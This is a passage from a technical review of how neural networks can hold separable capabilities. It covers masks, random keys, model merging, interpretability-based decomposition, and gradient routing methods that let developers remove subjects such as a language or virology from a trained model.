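Mallya and Lazebnik also tried reserving whole filters, the equivalent of neurons in an image network, which would let all the tasks run at once. They could free only about 30% of the filters before ImageNet accuracy dropped substantially, and most of those were in the last layers. With birds as the only added task, the error was 35.7%, compared with 24.2% when they freed individual weights.

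In *The Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis*, Renn, Sotnek and colleagues (2022) assigned each weight to at most one task. They gave five subnetworks 20% of one network's weights each and trained them all to classify pictures of clothing. Four reached 90% accuracy, and the fifth matched a dedicated network's 92%. In another network, one subnetwork scored 97% on handwritten digits and a second scored 86% on clothing, each using 10% of the weights. Dedicated networks scored 97% and 88%. Because the subnetworks share no weights, deleting one leaves the others unchanged. But if each task takes 10% of the weights, a network can hold at most ten tasks, and no task can benefit from what another has learned.

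### Many masks on one random network

One network can hold thousands of tasks if the masks may overlap freely and the weights never change. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) fixed every weight in a layer at +c or −c, chosen at random, and trained only a mask for each task. One of their training methods scores each weight, switches on the highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the error. There are so many possible masks that some turn the random weights into a good classifier.

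The largest test used permuted MNIST, a set of tasks made from small images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the 784 pixels of every image in its own fixed way. A network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons learned 2,500 such tasks and averaged 93.45% accuracy, compared with 94.71% for separately trained networks. Its average after ten tasks was about 93.7%, so adding almost 2,500 more lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

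The network also had to find the right mask from a single image, without being told the task. Wortsman and colleagues ran it once with the average of all the masks, then chose the mask that, if given slightly more weight, would most increase the output's confidence. This works if the other masks give uncertain answers on unfamiliar images. They acknowledge that it fails when a network is overconfident on the wrong task, and that it is limited on harder and less uniform problems.

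A harder test split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten categories each. The network was given the identity of each task and reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for separate models.

### Keys instead of masks

Cheung and colleagues trained the shared weights themselves and gave each task a random key. In the simplest version, the key is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer. The network multiplies the inputs by the key before applying the weights:

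y = W(cₖ ⊙ x),

where cₖ is the key for task k and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The matrix W is the sum of every task's own weights, each multiplied by that task's key. When the network applies key k, the signs on task k's weights cancel, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The other tasks' weights keep random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel out.

What remains is the same kind of crosstalk that limits a Hopfield network. With K tasks in a layer of M inputs, the noise, as a share of the signal, is about

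√((K−1)/M).

Cheung and colleagues trained networks on 50 permuted MNIST tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the last ten tasks averaged 97.6% with sign keys and 61.8% without keys. In a network with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, accuracy on the first task hardly changed while the network learned the other 49. They did not determine how many models could fit. Wortsman and colleagues later extended the comparison to 250 tasks, using random rotations, the type of key that had worked best. The noise column below applies the formula to a layer with 1,024 inputs.

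| Tasks | Estimated noise | Keys, 1,024 neurons per layer | Keys, 300 and 100 neurons | Masks, 1,024 neurons per layer | Separate networks, 1,024 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 97.2% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 94.7% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 87.8% | 64.6% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| 250 | 0.49 | 61.1% | 36.7% | 95.7% | 96.6% |

Beyond 50 tasks, the keyed networks did much worse than the masked ones, even though they were given the task's identity and the masked networks had to infer it. The smaller network began to fail with fewer tasks, as the formula predicts.

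### Where the learned information is

Masks and keys scale differently because the two methods store learned information in different places. A random key, which a computer can regenerate from a short seed, contains no information about its task, so everything the keyed network has learned must fit in its shared weights. With supermasks, the weights are random, so the masks contain everything the system has learned.

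A binary mask takes up to one bit per weight for each task. The network that learned 2,500 tasks has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 500 outputs, for a total of 315,200 weights. Its masks take up to 788 million bits, or 98.5 MB. The weights themselves would take 1.3 MB at 32 bits each, but because they are random, they can be regenerated from a stored seed. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the same network with trained weights would hold about 630,000 bits, the size of two masks.

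The 2,500 tasks are also very similar, because each is the same digit-recognition problem with the pixels in a different order. Specifying one order of 784 pixels takes about 6,400 bits, so a single digit classifier could handle all 2,500 tasks with about 2 MB of stored pixel orders. The experiment shows that a system can keep 2,500 masks separate, but it is weak evidence about how many different skills a network can hold.

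A mask that keeps few weights takes less space. If it keeps a fraction p of the weights, it can contain at most

−p log₂p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits per weight. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.29 at p = 0.05. In the test with 100 ImageNet tasks, Wortsman and colleagues varied the amount of storage. With 195 MB in total, or about 0.6 bits per weight per task, accuracy was 89.6%. With 65.5 MB, or 0.2 bits, it was 86.4%. Separate models for all the tasks would take 10,223 MB, so the masks save a great deal of space even though their total size grows with every task.

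PackNet's masks take less storage because they are nested. A weight first used for task 3 is also used for every later task, so PackNet only needs to store the number of that first task. This takes log₂N bits per weight to cover all N tasks. Four tasks need 2 bits per weight, or about 34 MB for VGG-16.

| Method | Where the learned information is | Stored outside the shared weights | What limits the number of tasks |
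|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Shared weights | log₂N bits per weight for all N tasks | Free weights run out |
| Disjoint subnetworks | Shared weights | One owner for each weight | Shares add up to at most 100% |
| Supermasks | Masks | Up to 1 bit per weight for each task | Storage, and finding the right mask |
| Random keys | Shared weights | A key for each task, or a seed | Noise from the other tasks |

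Wortsman and colleagues also tried to keep this storage from growing by putting the masks in a Hopfield network of fixed size. The number of weights in a Hopfield network grows with the square of the mask's length, so they masked neurons instead of weights, which made the masks shorter. On five tasks, each distinguishing two digits, the recovered masks averaged 97.4% accuracy. Five masks is far too few to test capacity, and a fixed-size memory reintroduces the crosstalk that separate masks avoid.

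Storing knowledge outside the network helps with isolation, because deleting a supermask removes everything the system learned about that task and leaves the other tasks unchanged. But it also means that the number of tasks doesn't indicate the capacity of the shared weights, just as the number of programs on a disk doesn't indicate the capacity of the processor that runs them.

### Merging models without masks

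Masks have since reappeared in language-model pretraining, where they tie parts of a network to particular sources of text. A larger body of work since 2022 asks whether fine-tuned models can share weights with no mask or key at all. *Merging* combines models that different people have fine-tuned from the same base model, without further training. The change that fine-tuning makes to the base weights θ₀ is a *task vector*, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The simplest merge adds the average of the task vectors to the base:

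θ = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ)/k.

Summing LoRA adapters follows the same principle.

Published results on merging more models conflict. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts 2023 experiments by Ilharco and colleagues in which merged pairs of image classifiers kept 98.9% of the separate models' performance and a merge of eight kept 91.2%. One model trained on all eight tasks together reached 99.4%, so the tasks fit in one network and the loss came from merging.

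Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found that performance improved as they merged more models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine subjects, including algebra, biology and programming, and evaluated 10,866 merges. The average prediction error followed

L = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where k is the number of merged models, L∞ is the error that remains however many are merged, and b is small. With b = 0, merging five models gives 90% of the improvement between one and nine. Larger base models had lower errors at every k.

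The two results measure different things. Ilharco and colleagues also published a rising curve, but its average included tasks whose vectors they had not yet added, so a merge could improve just by covering more of the tasks. The scaling law has a similar feature because it averages over random selections of models, so a merge of k models includes the algebra model with probability k/9.

Its theory also explains how the average can improve while individual skills fade. Each task vector consists of a part common to all the models and a part of its own. Averaging k vectors keeps the common part at full strength and multiplies each model's own part by 1/k. The random variation between merges then shrinks, which lowers the average error. But in a merge of nine models, the algebra model's own part is reduced to one-ninth of its original strength. A developer can use the law to decide when to stop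 adding models, but it does not measure how many separate skills a merge retains.

Merging related models can also help each of them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, merged adapters trained on physics, chemistry and biology. On one physics test, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 56.7 with the merged adapters and 50.6 with the physics adapter alone. Adding adapters for finance and medicine lowered the score to 55.2, but a larger model improved slightly on the same test with all five adapters.

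In the more general tests with two to ten adapters, scores stopped rising at about four to six. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, one merging method scored 64.5% with two adapters, 71.1% with six and 69.9% with ten. Scores on other benchmarks hardly changed after four adapters, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

### Why some merges fail

The same team explains the plateau by treating the weights of each adapter as random numbers with variance σ² and correlation ρ between adapters. The average of n adapters has variance

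σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

If ρ = 0.2, the variance falls from σ² for one adapter to 0.36σ² for five and 0.28σ² for ten, and it never falls below 0.2σ². This explains the diminishing changes in the weights. Extending the pattern to test scores is an assumption, and the formula applies equally to useful skills and noise.

Averages can also hide a complete failure on one task. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned several language models on eight tests of language understanding and merged the eight versions of each. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, merging by simple averaging reduced performance by a mean of 17.4%. Accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy at recognising duplicate questions fell from 88.0% to 63.2%. On WNLI, a test of what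 pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%.

Adapters from a public collection were also merged in 25 groups of eight. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30%, and only one group kept every task within 10% of its original score.

Some of these scores may exaggerate how much ability the merge destroyed. WNLI has two possible answers, so 19.7% is far worse than guessing. DARE, a merging method that randomly drops weight changes and enlarges the rest, scored exactly 0% on two other tests with two possible answers. A model that had only lost the skill should score about 50% if it still answered in the right format, so the merges may have reversed or garbled the answers.

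Cao and colleagues tested five merging methods and concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the method. The task had a highly significant effect, and the method did not. But on the 7-billion-parameter model, DARE lost 62.6%, compared with 17.4% for simple averaging, so a poor method can increase the loss.

They then merged all 28 pairs of the eight tasks in a smaller model and looked for measurements that predicted the loss. Conflicts between weight changes, such as one model raising a weight and the other lowering it, did not significantly predict the loss. The distance between the two fine-tuned models' last-layer representations of the same input was a better predictor, and it correlated with the loss for every method except DARE. In one group of eight adapters, the worst task lost 70.8%. Replacing that task with one whose representations were closer to the others cut the worst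 loss to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another.

Their theorem shows that if two models' representations of the same inputs are Δ apart, no merged representation can be closer than Δ/2 to both, so the larger squared error is at least Δ²/4. It also shows that some weighted average of any number of models keeps the error below Δ²/2. But the theorem assumes that every weighted average of the models has a low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with averages that fail at one of their tasks. The correlation with distance is better evidence than the theorem, although Cao and colleagues measured it on a few tasks.

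The curvature of the loss may reconcile these findings with the role of weight conflicts. If merging shifts the weights by δ from task k's optimum, the task's loss rises by about ½δᵀHₖδ, where the matrix Hₖ measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Opposing changes do little damage in directions where the loss is flat, so counting all conflicts equally would be a poor way to predict the damage. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) proves a bound of this type, based on how the tasks' curvatures overlap and how their task vectors align.

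No single predictor of merging success is likely to work for every method. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an analysis in which different merging methods shared only 46.7% of their predictors. Whether a property helped or hurt was the same across methods 55.3% of the time.

### Reducing the loss

Some methods remove conflicts between tasks after fine-tuning. TIES drops the smallest weight changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest, while DARE makes the task vectors so sparse that two of them seldom change the same weight. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that even methods such as TIES get worse as the number of tasks grows.

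Another approach changes the fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on its own task without limiting how its behavior changes on other tasks. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) shows that adding other models' task vectors can substantially impair an existing specialist. The paper proposes training each specialist to keep the base model's predictions on other tasks, which makes its task vector less disruptive in a merge.

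Masks give the most complete recovery of the performance lost in merging. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) adds up the task vectors, then builds a binary mask for each task that switches off the merged weight changes that don't resemble that task's original vector. The masked models regain the full performance of the separate models. The usual interpretation is that merging hides task information without destroying it.

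The supermask results make that interpretation less certain. A mask can contain enough information to extract a skill even from random weights, and these masks come from comparing the merged weights with the original fine-tuned ones. Full recovery therefore shows that the merged weights and the mask together contain the skill, but not how much of it is in the merged weights alone.

Later methods also store separate data for each task. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) describes EMR-Merging, which stores a mask and a scaling factor per task, and TSV-C, which stores a compressed version of each task vector. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, a full copy takes 14 GB and an uncompressed mask takes 0.875 GB. Eight tasks would need 35 GB for the base model, the merged vector and eight masks, compared with 112 GB for eight full copies.

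Withholding one of these masks removes a task less thoroughly than deleting a supermask does. The merged vector still includes that task's changes, and anyone with the weights might be able to recover the skill by building a new mask or fine-tuning the model.

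## How separable are capabilities after ordinary training?

Masks, keys and task vectors all require someone to decide in advance which tasks to keep apart. Ordinary training only reduces a network's error, so any separation between capabilities is a by-product. Researchers look for this separation by switching off parts of the trained network or recording which parts each task uses.

### Separate weights, even for the same function

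Csordás and colleagues also used their masks to test whether a trained network reuses weights when it needs the same function twice. Each mask starts with a 0.9 probability of keeping each weight. Training then adjusts the mask to reduce the error on one function, with a penalty for keeping weights. The remaining weights can perform the function.

They tested for reuse with a network that adds two separate pairs of numbers, since a single adder could serve both pairs. But the masks for the two additions shared few weights. The separation was cleanest in an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to hold information over many steps. Removing the weights for the first addition cut its accuracy to 2%, barely better than guessing, and left the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second cut its accuracy to 2% and left the first at 99%. The network had learned addition twice, which uses more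 weights than necessary but makes each copy easy to remove.

Addition and multiplication are less alike, yet their masks overlapped near the input and output neurons that both operations used. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. They suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network would have to bring the pairs to it in the same format, and ordinary weights have trouble moving data without also transforming it.

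Separation can also occur within what a person would call one capability. In the SCAN task, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on the whole task, then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own, though the examples still covered every rule for combining commands. In an LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move, and the masked network did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The network had apparently used some weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule.

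Image classifiers also had weights specific to one class. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, applying a mask learned from nine classes sharply reduced accuracy on the tenth and hardly affected the others. With the weights specific to aeroplanes removed, the network classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to be photographed against blue backgrounds. The test may exaggerate the effect, because training a mask on only nine classes rewards never predicting the tenth.

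### Separate subspaces on shared neurons

Even if two functions use all the same neurons, they may use different directions in the space of activations. Saha and colleagues look for such directions by multiplying the activations by a matrix Q and dividing the resulting coordinates into three blocks: one for each function and a residual block for everything else. They try three increasingly general forms of Q, which can only reorder the neurons, rotate the space, or also stretch and tilt it. To test a block, they set its coordinates to zero at every time step, convert all the coordinates back into activations, and let the network continue.

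One of their tasks presents noisy motion and colour signals and a cue indicating which one to report. They trained ten recurrent networks of 256 neurons each, with the tanh nonlinearity, which levels off at −1 and +1. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Block set to zero | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
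| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Their index of selective damage is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Here it is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 percentage points, or about 0.28. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave an index of almost zero, so the separation appeared only when Q could stretch and tilt the space.

A map with that much freedom might create a separation that the network does not have. To check, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps for each network, which stretched by the same amounts but in random directions. These maps had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers reached only 0.010. The separation therefore reflects something about the network, although finding it requires the right map.

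The nonlinearity affects whether the separation is visible in single neurons. Saha and colleagues found that only 30% of neurons were specialised for one of two unrelated tasks in the tanh networks trained on eleven tasks, where knocking out neurons had failed to separate the two. With softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, 74% were specialised and the index was 0.59. Rotating the space raised the index to 0.73.

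Related tasks did not separate under any map. For one such pair, comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing them after a delay, the best index was 0.05 with softplus and zero with tanh. The delayed task includes the comparison, so removing the comparison must damage both tasks. An operator might still remove only the delayed version, but this would not show up in the index, which requires selective damage in both directions.

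The motion and colour networks also show that a direction can carry information the network doesn't need. The direction that best predicts the strength of the motion signal accounts for 77% of its variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The selective damage levelled off only when each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions. Seventeen subspaces of 15 dimensions would fit into 256 dimensions if nothing else used the space. But removing the residual lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so part of the space works like a shared core. Saha and colleagues have separated only two functions at a time and list larger numbers as an open question.

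For language models, their evidence is weaker. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), they searched for one subspace for grammar and another for meaning. They then tested whether the grammar subspace could retrieve a sentence with the same structure, and whether the meaning subspace could retrieve a paraphrase. A score of 0 means both subspaces do equally well, and 1 means only the intended one works. Reordering the neurons gave 0 for both properties, while the most flexible map gave 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

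According to the abstract, these functions separate when a subspace is ablated (switched off), but the experiments on language and image models measured only retrieval. A subspace that is good for retrieving grammar could be as dispensable as the single motion direction. Saha and colleagues propose testing behaviour next.

### Splitting a language model's weights into components

Deleting single facts from a weight matrix requires a list of what the matrix stores, and a trained language model doesn't come with one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such a list from a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They wrote 24 of its weight matrices as sums of components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to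 activations and back.

There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the model needs as few components as possible for each token. A second network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each component matters for each token. The method then removes unneeded components, fully or partly, and adjusts the components so that the removals hardly change the output. It chooses some removals at random and others *adversarially*, by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

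Testing different combinations matters because two components can cancel each other. Removing both might change nothing, but both count as necessary because removing either one alone would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 components, and the decomposition used 9,972. On average, a token needs 205 of them, or 2.1%. Many have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words about time. In the third layer, six respond to the first characters of emoticons and little else. These components do not correspond to attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Each of the second layer's query and key components, which determine where the model attends, spans more than one head.

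The number of components seems to depend partly on the model, not just the method. Four further runs allowed between half and four times as many components, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The main run's count was higher, so the number also depends on how the decomposition is run or how the components are counted.

Each of the six matrices in a layer can have at most 768 components whose directions are all perpendicular, for a total of 4,608 per layer. The four layers each used between 848 and 3,709 components, so none exceeded that total, although a single matrix might have exceeded its limit of 768. This agrees with Bushnaq's early results on GPT-2 Small.

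### Sufficient components and necessary components

Removing some components has quite specific effects. After the text "< u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">". Removing two components cut this to 0.046 and moved probability to other closing marks, such as ")", so the model still predicted a closing mark but no longer the right type. Bushnaq and colleagues did not report how the removal affected unrelated text, so this is only half of a double dissociation.

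Finding all the components behind one prediction is harder. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. With all but six components switched off, the probability rises to 0.895. Four of the six carry information about the princess's gender, and two detect the verb and favour a pronoun. These six are not the complete circuit, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose how far to switch the other components back on.

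A search that took such attacks into account found 150 components, but the adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443. Some of the extra components suppress competing predictions. The same search on "The prince lost" found 160 components for predicting "his", 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the first set.

The first masks of Csordás and colleagues have the same limitation as the set of six, since a subset can perform a function without containing everything the full network uses for it. The researchers therefore also inverted their masks to test what happens when the subset is deleted.

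### Components that are almost always needed

Two components in the second attention layer matter for 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had relied on that component. Other components are less widely used but still common, such as one that responds to punctuation and similar boundaries and matters for 16% of tokens.

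A component in the last attention layer seems to set the usual size of the activations, and removing it essentially destroyed the bracket prediction. Such components belong to the shared core, because assigning them to one capability would make almost every other capability depend on that capability.

Reconstruction is also imperfect. The original model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of average prediction error, was 2.71. Keeping only the components marked as needed raised the loss to 2.94, about what the model had reached after 12% of its training compute. Randomly removing unneeded components raised it from 2.71 to 2.84.

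Adversarial removals did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to choose its removals, and 25 when it had 160. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but some combinations of components marked as unneeded are not safe to remove.

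### Does training stop circuits from interacting?

Training should keep unrelated circuits from interfering with one another. If one circuit disturbed another's output, the prediction error would rise, and training would change the weights to reduce it. The small networks that learned to cancel interference between features are an example.

The claim that language models have separable capabilities after ordinary training still rests mostly on argument. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise it could not be decomposed. The figure of 205 components per token is a measurement, but the method used to get it rewards using fewer components. They also report that MLP components tend to interact in simple ways, even though the method did not select for this. They call the empirical work on that point preliminary.

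The argument also doesn't fully cover switching capabilities off, because ordinary training reduces interference only in the complete network, on the kinds of input in the training data. It never runs the network with a circuit missing, so it does not reward circuits for working without one another. Two circuits could produce errors that cancel each other, and the complete network would still perform perfectly. The damage from adversarial removals fits this explanation, although a faulty decomposition could also cause it.

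### Neurons and parameters active in many tasks

Larger language models appear much less separable when researchers compare which neurons and parameters different tasks use. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 tasks from SuperNI, a collection of tasks with written instructions, in Llama3-3B and Qwen3-4B. The paper counted a neuron as active for a task if the neuron's average output over the task's data was clearly different from zero. For parameters, it averaged the squared gradient, which measures how sensitive the task's error is to a small change in the parameter.

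Wang and colleagues found that each task used a small part of the layers they examined, but most of that part was also active in other tasks. Some neurons and parameters were active in all 15 tasks. They compare these groups of neurons and parameters to basic abilities that many tasks combine, and they use the idea to design a training method that keeps the groups apart.

They also added eight small LoRA experts to each model and recorded the four that each task used most. Many tasks used the same experts, but the design made this unavoidable. With 15 tasks and four experts recorded for each, the average expert serves 7.5 tasks, however different the tasks are. The overlap in neurons and parameters is better evidence because the design did not force it.

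Even so, a neuron can be active during a task without being necessary for it. All 15 tasks involve reading instructions and producing text, so a neuron that responds to punctuation could be active in every one. The experiment did not test whether switching off a neuron made any task worse. The gradients are more direct evidence about training, where tasks that share a parameter can conflict.

### Do these results conflict?

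| Study | Trained networks | Unit compared | Test of separation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Small networks for arithmetic, commands and images | Weights | Remove one function's weights | Two additions separate almost completely |
| Saha and colleagues | Recurrent networks with 256 neurons | Subspaces | Remove one subspace | Unrelated tasks separate, overlapping ones do not |
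| Bushnaq and colleagues | Language model with 67 million parameters | Components of weight matrices | Remove components on each token | 2.1% needed per token, a few almost always |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters | Neurons and parameters | None, only activity and gradients | Most active parts serve several tasks |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different units. A neuron can be active in two tasks even though each task depends on a different direction involving that neuron, as in the tanh networks. Averaging over a whole task also hides differences between tokens. The component that attends to recent tokens would probably count as active in all 15 instruction tasks, but most of the 205 components needed for a given token could still be specialised.

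Csordás and colleagues found that weight sharing depends on whether tasks share inputs and outputs, which also helps explain the difference. Their two addition tasks had separate input and output neurons and used mostly separate weights. All tasks in a language model use the same token embeddings and output layer, so from their result we would expect considerable weight sharing there.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this sharing prevents isolation. If the shared parts only handle general language, an operator could leave them on and remove the parts specialised for each task. If they carry out steps specific to several tasks, removing one task will damage others, just as removing the comparison damages the delayed comparison. A direct test would remove the components or subspace that each of the 15 instruction tasks needs, one task at a time, and measure the other 14 after each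 removal. None of the four studies did this.

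## How many capabilities have been gated in language models?

Developers can decide before training which weights each kind of text may change, rather than search a finished model for separable parts. They can later remove those weights, along with what the model learned from that text. Since 2024, researchers have built removable sets of weights in this way for a language, four technical fields, twenty topics of children's stories and about six million encyclopedia articles.

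### Choosing which weights learn from a text

Training on a batch of text takes a forward pass, in which the network predicts the text, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients that determine how each weight should change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. The network learns as usual where the mask is 1, but the text cannot change the weights behind any point where it is 0. This concentrates what the network learns about a chosen subject in a region that the experimenters picked in advance.

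One test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. Researchers added neurons to some layers, trained the model so that stories mentioning forests, trees or woodland mainly changed the added neurons, and then deleted those neurons. A short round of training on the other stories repaired some of the damage. The researchers compared this with *data filtering*, which means training a new model without the forest stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to handle forest stories than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

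Missing labels weaken filtering because the model learns from every story the filter overlooks. Cloud and colleagues attribute routing's advantage to *absorption*. Once the labelled stories have trained the added neurons, those neurons also help predict similar unlabelled stories, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

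Removal was less selective in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general ability more than biology. Further training reversed most of both increases, leaving the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology texts and 0.03 above it on web text.

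*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) makes the separation stricter with *selective gradient masking*. This method reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target subject and treats each text according to its label.

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
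| Labelled as something else | Shared weights only | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. The shared weights have already been trained to work without them, because the reserved weights are off whenever the model trains on text labelled as something else. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, which disturbed learning in other weights and still let text on the target subject change some weights it should not have. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally and then discard those for the shared weights.

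Researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons per layer for Spanish. No matter how many Spanish stories lacked labels, selective masking removed more Spanish than gradient routing. It also preserved English better than gradient routing, but not as well as filtering. Across models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the shared weights of the larger models. The researchers also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where selective masking slowed learning of other subjects by 6%.

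### Several modules in one model

Each of those models had a single switch. Roland and colleagues built models with several, using *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM). Every MLP in the transformer has a large core that is always on, and a small module for each subject the developer wants to control. For an input h, the output of the layer is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …,

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if its gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The developer sets the gates, and a setting applies to every token. The attention layers and the embeddings belong to the shared core, together with the core MLPs.

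When the model trains on virology text, the shared core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability the developer chooses. The other modules are off and don't change.

On general text, the core always predicts and learns. The method also switches on one random module with another chosen probability, and that module learns from the general text too. This prepares the core for deployment, where some gates will be open and others closed. In the main test on technical fields, the core learned from half of the special batches, and a random module was switched on for a fifth of the general ones.

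### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text from each subject and convert the loss into a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit the curve

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps after which the baseline reached any particular loss. The compute ratio is that number for the tested model's loss, divided by the same number for the baseline's final loss. Suppose the baseline trained for 100,000 steps. If a model with its virology gate closed predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60,000, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6.

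Loss falls slowly late in training, so a ratio well below 1 can mean only a small difference in loss. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero, a ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's. Ideally a closed gate would have a ratio of zero, but no method gets near that without ruining the model. A model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from its general knowledge of English, so the ratio of a model trained on filtered data is a fairer target.

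In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised one of the two training probabilities, the probability that the core learns from gated topics, from 0 to 1. The ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics with open gates and from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics with closed gates. At a probability of 1, closing a gate still lowered performance, but retraining brought the topic back to 0.97, so the core had learned most of the topic and the closed gate only suppressed it.

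### From four story topics to twenty

The first full test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions each had their own module, and the other 44 topics formed the general data. Each MLP had 1,856 core neurons and 192 in each module, so with one gate open it had 2,048, the same as the baseline.

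Roland and colleagues compared this single model with five filtered ones. One filtered model was trained on only the 44 general topics, and each of the others was trained on those plus one of the four. The table gives average compute ratios and covers three other methods.

| Method | General topics | Gated topics, open | Gated topics, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Five filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
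| Filtered model with a LoRA adapter per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| One expert per topic, no shared core (DEMix) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM's scores were within about 0.02 of filtering's in every column. The closed topics still scored 0.77 because stories about aliens use much the same language as other stories. The effect of closing a gate is easier to see in the text the model writes. Given the start of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the alien gate was open. With the gate closed, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

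DEMix did badly because it has no large shared core. Each of its experts had to learn basic English from text on its own topic, and there was little text on the four gated topics. Giving each capability a completely separate block of neurons would cause the same problem in any model whose capabilities depend on shared knowledge.

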